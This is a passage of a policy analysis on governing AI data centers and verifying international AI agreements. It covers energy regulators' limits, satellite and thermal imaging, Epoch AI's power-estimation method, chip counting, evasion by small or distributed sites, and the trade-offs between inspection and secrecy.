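Energy regulators have no mandate over AI and little knowledge of it. A commission that refused to connect a data center because it distrusted the owner's models would probably lose in court. FERC has already rejected parts of PJM's connection plan for going beyond its authority, even though that plan was about electricity. Legislators could instead ask energy officials to collect facts about ownership and power use and pass them to an AI regulator, but they would first have to change some existing rules. For example, the Texas Legislature barred utilities from sharing what customers tell them about duplicate connection requests with anyone except the state's utility regulator and ERCOT.

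Large owners may also use their investments to weaken the rules. The Dalles shows how much a town can come to depend on one company's taxes. In September 2026, Texas regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and extended project deadlines (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). By mid-November, state environmental officials had resumed reviewing data center permits (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Neither change proves that companies captured the regulators, since the pause in permit reviews was always meant to be temporary and the fee may have been a bad idea. But a state that wants the investment has a reason to relax its rules. Local residents push for tighter limits, and they have won temporary bans, so owners don't always prevail.

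Governments could abuse these powers too. If officials could cut off a company's compute without explaining why, they could use that power against political opponents as easily as against dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, adding procedural safeguards and regularly reviewing which technologies the rules cover.

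Some rules could protect the companies that are already ahead, though ordinary compliance costs are unlikely to do so at the frontier. Texas's minimum study fee of $100,000, for example, is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier site. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that duties on operators would have a limited effect on competition because they would cover only very large providers and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. A construction ban is a much bigger concern, because a newcomer would have to rent from the existing owners.

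A country with few sites can't do much with any of these levers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest hosting compute could help states that have neither the leading developers, as the United States does, nor a market as important as the EU's, but most of those states host little or no advanced compute. If one of them attracted a large campus and then imposed strict rules, the operator might move its customers' work to another country. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore describes adoption by many countries as essential. A small host could still insist on inspections before construction, when the company most needs its consent, but it would have more influence if neighboring countries asked for the same terms.

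## Checking an international agreement by counting sites and power

If several countries agreed on rules for AI, each would want evidence that the others were following them. Verification means collecting that evidence. Inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, how many there are and what they are doing.

How much inspectors need to know depends on the agreement. To check a cap on the compute each country owns, they would need to know only where the chips are and how many there are. To check a ban on training runs above a certain size, or a rule that companies test models before releasing them, they would also need to know what the chips are doing.

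*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, points out that a government planning to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of finding a hidden data center but only a 20% chance of noticing a banned training run at one they already knew about. The government would use the known site and have an 80% chance of getting away with it, even if better satellites made hidden sites easier to find.

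### Evidence from permits, power and images

A large data center produces evidence of its location and size long before it opens.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building and air-quality permits | Location, owner, planned size and number of generators | Plans change, and many governments don't publish permits |
| Grid connection and substation | The most power the site can take from the grid | Leaves out power generated on site |
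| Power contract | How much electricity the buyer expects to need, and when | May cover several sites |
| Satellite images | Construction progress and cooling equipment | Can't show what is inside |
| Thermal images | Which buildings are giving off heat | Can't distinguish AI from other computing |
| Inspection | Number and type of chips | Needs the host's consent |

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, with centimeter resolution, but they must either get permission or fly in secret, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

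Satellite images can also expose a misleading announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, its developer, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and part of the foundation was still exposed in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 was unrealistic.

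Combining images with public records works better than using either alone. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility published a map showing an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. Satellite images later showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, which suggested it would add another 150 MW. The utility's figures confirmed this. The site had permits for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

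The Federation of American Scientists finds that images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, because little changes outside once the computers are running. Thermal images might help monitor finished sites. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at 3.5-meter resolution, which may be enough to tell a working data hall from an empty one.

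### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI's database of data centers shows how much outsiders can learn without entering a site. Epoch's researchers find sites through news, permits, social media and sometimes luck. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings, which looked like Amazon's in Indiana. They found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while searching for a Meta site in Ohio.

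Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database names three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating size, because it has to match the heat the computers give off. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate:

power of computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat

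The allowance covers heat from lighting and electrical equipment. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI thinks its figure for a site's computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Stargate Abilene, estimates of total facility power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW across eight buildings. The researchers settled on 147 MW per building, or about 1.2 GW in total.

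The method can also produce large errors. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its capacity at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. An inspection agency that made the same mistake could wrongly accuse a country of hiding a gigawatt of capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something suspicious should first ask for an explanation. They could then investigate the site more closely and, only in extreme cases, demand that it shut down.

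Epoch AI argues that the huge chillers at large sites are hard to hide. But Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power. Sites in other countries can also be harder to study. Substations in China are often indoors, and where permits aren't published, researchers know much less about what a company plans to build next.

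As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, not because it is hidden. By the central estimate, the database still omits the equivalent of more than 10 million H100s, several times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so a treaty would need a far more complete list.

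### From megawatts to chips

At the end of 2025, Stargate Abilene had roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and its computing equipment could draw just over 200 MW. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment in the racks. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment could therefore hold:

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 50,000 chips

With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, an estimate of 100 MW could mean anything from 71 to 140 MW, enough for roughly 36,000 to 70,000 chips. The number of chips also depends on whether the 100 MW covers the whole facility. If it does, cooling and other overheads might take 29 MW, leaving enough for about 36,000 chips.

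An agreement would also have to define what counts as one chip. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a unit containing two GPUs, but people in the industry often count each GPU as one GB200, as the Abilene figure does. Two governments using different definitions could count the same computers and get totals that differ by a factor of two.

Power limits the number of chips more reliably than it limits compute. By the figures in Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts, so 100 MW could run about 83,000 of them. If the owner replaced them with 50,000 GB200s, the site would have 40% fewer chips but about 50% more compute. A ceiling of 83,000 chips would still hold, while a ceiling of 83,000 H100-equivalents would not. (The chip ceiling could fail too if companies switched to chips that each used much less power.)

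Compute at a single site can grow much faster than power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects it to have 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028. Anyone tracking only power would see a two-thirds increase and could miss that compute had more than quadrupled.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed limit on power would allow about 6.5 times as much compute after four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or count the chips by type.

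Equal power limits would also leave China with less compute, since Huawei's chips provide much less compute per megawatt than Nvidia's. China would have good reason to reject a treaty that measured only megawatts, unless it expected its chips to catch up.

### Why some chips would escape the count

On-site gas plants don't appear in the grid operator's records, so they affect a count based on paperwork more than one based on images. Their turbines are visible from above and usually need air permits. Inspectors could also ask for gas supply records, though those would show how much fuel a site burned, not how many chips it had.

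Small sites make an agreement harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that one computer program for finding data centers in satellite images missed four, all under 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They also cite an estimate of around 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, most of which presumably have few or no AI chips. Developers can train one model across several sites, so a group of small data centers could together exceed a training limit even if each appeared to comply.

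Small sites will also get harder to find. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, the same compute would need less than 1 MW four years from now. Scher and Thiergart think looking for secret data centers may work if an agreement covers only those with more than about 50,000 chips, roughly the size of the 100 MW site in the example above, but they doubt it would work for smaller ones.

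An agreement also has to settle which country's total includes compute that one country hosts for another. The chips at Stargate UAE will be in the Emirates, but OpenAI will use many of them. A cap based on location would count those chips against the UAE, while a cap based on the user would count them against the United States. If the agreement didn't specify which rule applied, both countries could leave them out. A country that hadn't signed could also rent compute to one that had, so Baker and colleagues want every country that hosts large amounts of compute to take part.

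For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding the buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the plant and later check whether a random sample is where the owners say it is. They could mostly leave alone data centers that aren't used for AI. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean monitoring much more than AI.

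But millions of chips are already in use without such a register. Estimates based on sales, such as those in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, leave out chips smuggled into China. A count based on sites can include those chips if researchers find the building, so each method can include chips the other misses. If the two totals differed greatly, inspectors would know that they still had chips to find, but not where to look.

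### What the chips are doing

Electricity use can help identify a data center because it stays high day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. It can't reliably show that the computers are training an AI model, because other work, such as a climate simulation, can also use a lot of power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other computing as AI training.

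A training run can also use too little power to stand out. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than two of today's racks use.

Inspectors could instead ask the operator to declare all of a site's work, then compare the total with the site's capacity. A site with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounted for 30 million, the operator would have to explain the other 6 million, perhaps by showing that some chips were idle. Inspectors could test that explanation with sensors that measure each chip's power. But if their measurements could be off by 10%, inspectors might miss 3.6 million chip-hours, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month.

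An operator's account of its work could also be false. Inspectors could check it by rerunning random parts of a training run on a separate cluster and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues think this could work, but operators might find ways to fake the records. Inspectors would also have to trust the cluster, and the developer would have to be sure it wouldn't leak the model.

Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler method for an agreement that bans large training runs but allows companies to keep running finished models. The owner would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together in the usual way. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The slow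 connections might block some legitimate work with images or video, and training methods that need less communication could make the limits useless. The method seems more promising as a temporary measure than as the basis for a treaty meant to last decades.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Ansari all conclude that inspectors could start finding and counting chips much sooner than they could reliably check how people use them.

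| Method | What it would check | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting sites and counting chips | Where and how many | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring a site's total power | Roughly how many | Usable now | Ansari |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Where, how many and what they are doing | Needs little preparation, but reliability is unclear | Baker and colleagues |
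| Chips that report their own location | Where | 2 to 4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Power sensors and network taps beside the chips | What they are doing | Needs substantial research | Baker and colleagues |
| Meters inside the chips | How much computing they do | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |

If chip companies started work on built-in meters at the beginning of 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, an agreement would depend heavily on inspections and people.

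Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined government could hide a site from them. They have more confidence in information from staff, because a large group of people is hard to keep quiet. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. But a government could use a small, closely watched team, and developers will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

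These time estimates assume that governments cooperate. Visiting a data center is technically easy, but a country has to let the inspectors in.

### Installing meters and arranging access during construction

Inspectors can check some things only while a data center is under construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear facilities during construction to check that the design has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could do the same at data centers. Satellite images taken before the roof goes on may also show where the rows of racks will stand.

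Power meters are also easier to install before the computers arrive. An electrician could do it then, whereas adding meters later might mean switching off racks that are earning money or waiting until the owner replaces the chips. A site with 50,000 chips and 72 chips per rack has about 700 racks, so putting one meter on each rack would take about 700 meters instead of the 50,000 needed to meter every chip, although the measurements would be less precise.

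Equipment that attaches to individual chips is less urgent, because most frontier sites will replace their chips within a few years. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof box that would hold existing chips and a small processor to monitor them. They estimate it would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Relying on security features inside the chips could be much more expensive if those features proved flawed. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

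A government that might later join an agreement should ask for a right of entry, meters on the racks and space for inspectors' equipment before it approves a site or an expansion, because it has the most bargaining power then. Even without a treaty, the country's own AI regulator could use the same meters.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and lists of targets

Developers have good reason to fear inspections. A visitor who copied a model's weights could steal something that cost billions of dollars, and a monitoring device could contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the devices and limit how much information can leave the site. For example, a test might report only whether a training run followed the rules. Counting chips is less intrusive because inspectors don't need to see models or code.

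Governments may refuse even a simple count at some sites, because a large data center may also run their classified networks. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because it could make verification much harder. The US Air Force's plan to lease land on five bases could create this problem, depending on how close the data centers would be to secret work. China would probably object to inspections at its own military sites, or demand equal access to US bases.

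A complete list of sites could also help an enemy choose what to attack. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) ranks physical attack among the most serious threats to AI data centers, along with cyberattacks and power failures. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk, and suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the danger. But data centers are easier to damage than missile silos. Iran's drones disrupted Amazon's cloud services in the Gulf for more than six months.

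For the largest sites, a treaty's list of data centers would add little to what an attacker could already learn from company announcements and satellite images. It would reveal more about small sites, and about details such as which substation or cooling system a site couldn't run without. Inspectors could keep those details confidential, and most agreements wouldn't need them. The list would be more useful to attackers if the treaty had to cover thousands of small data centers to stop countries from training models across them, because many of those sites would otherwise be hard to find.
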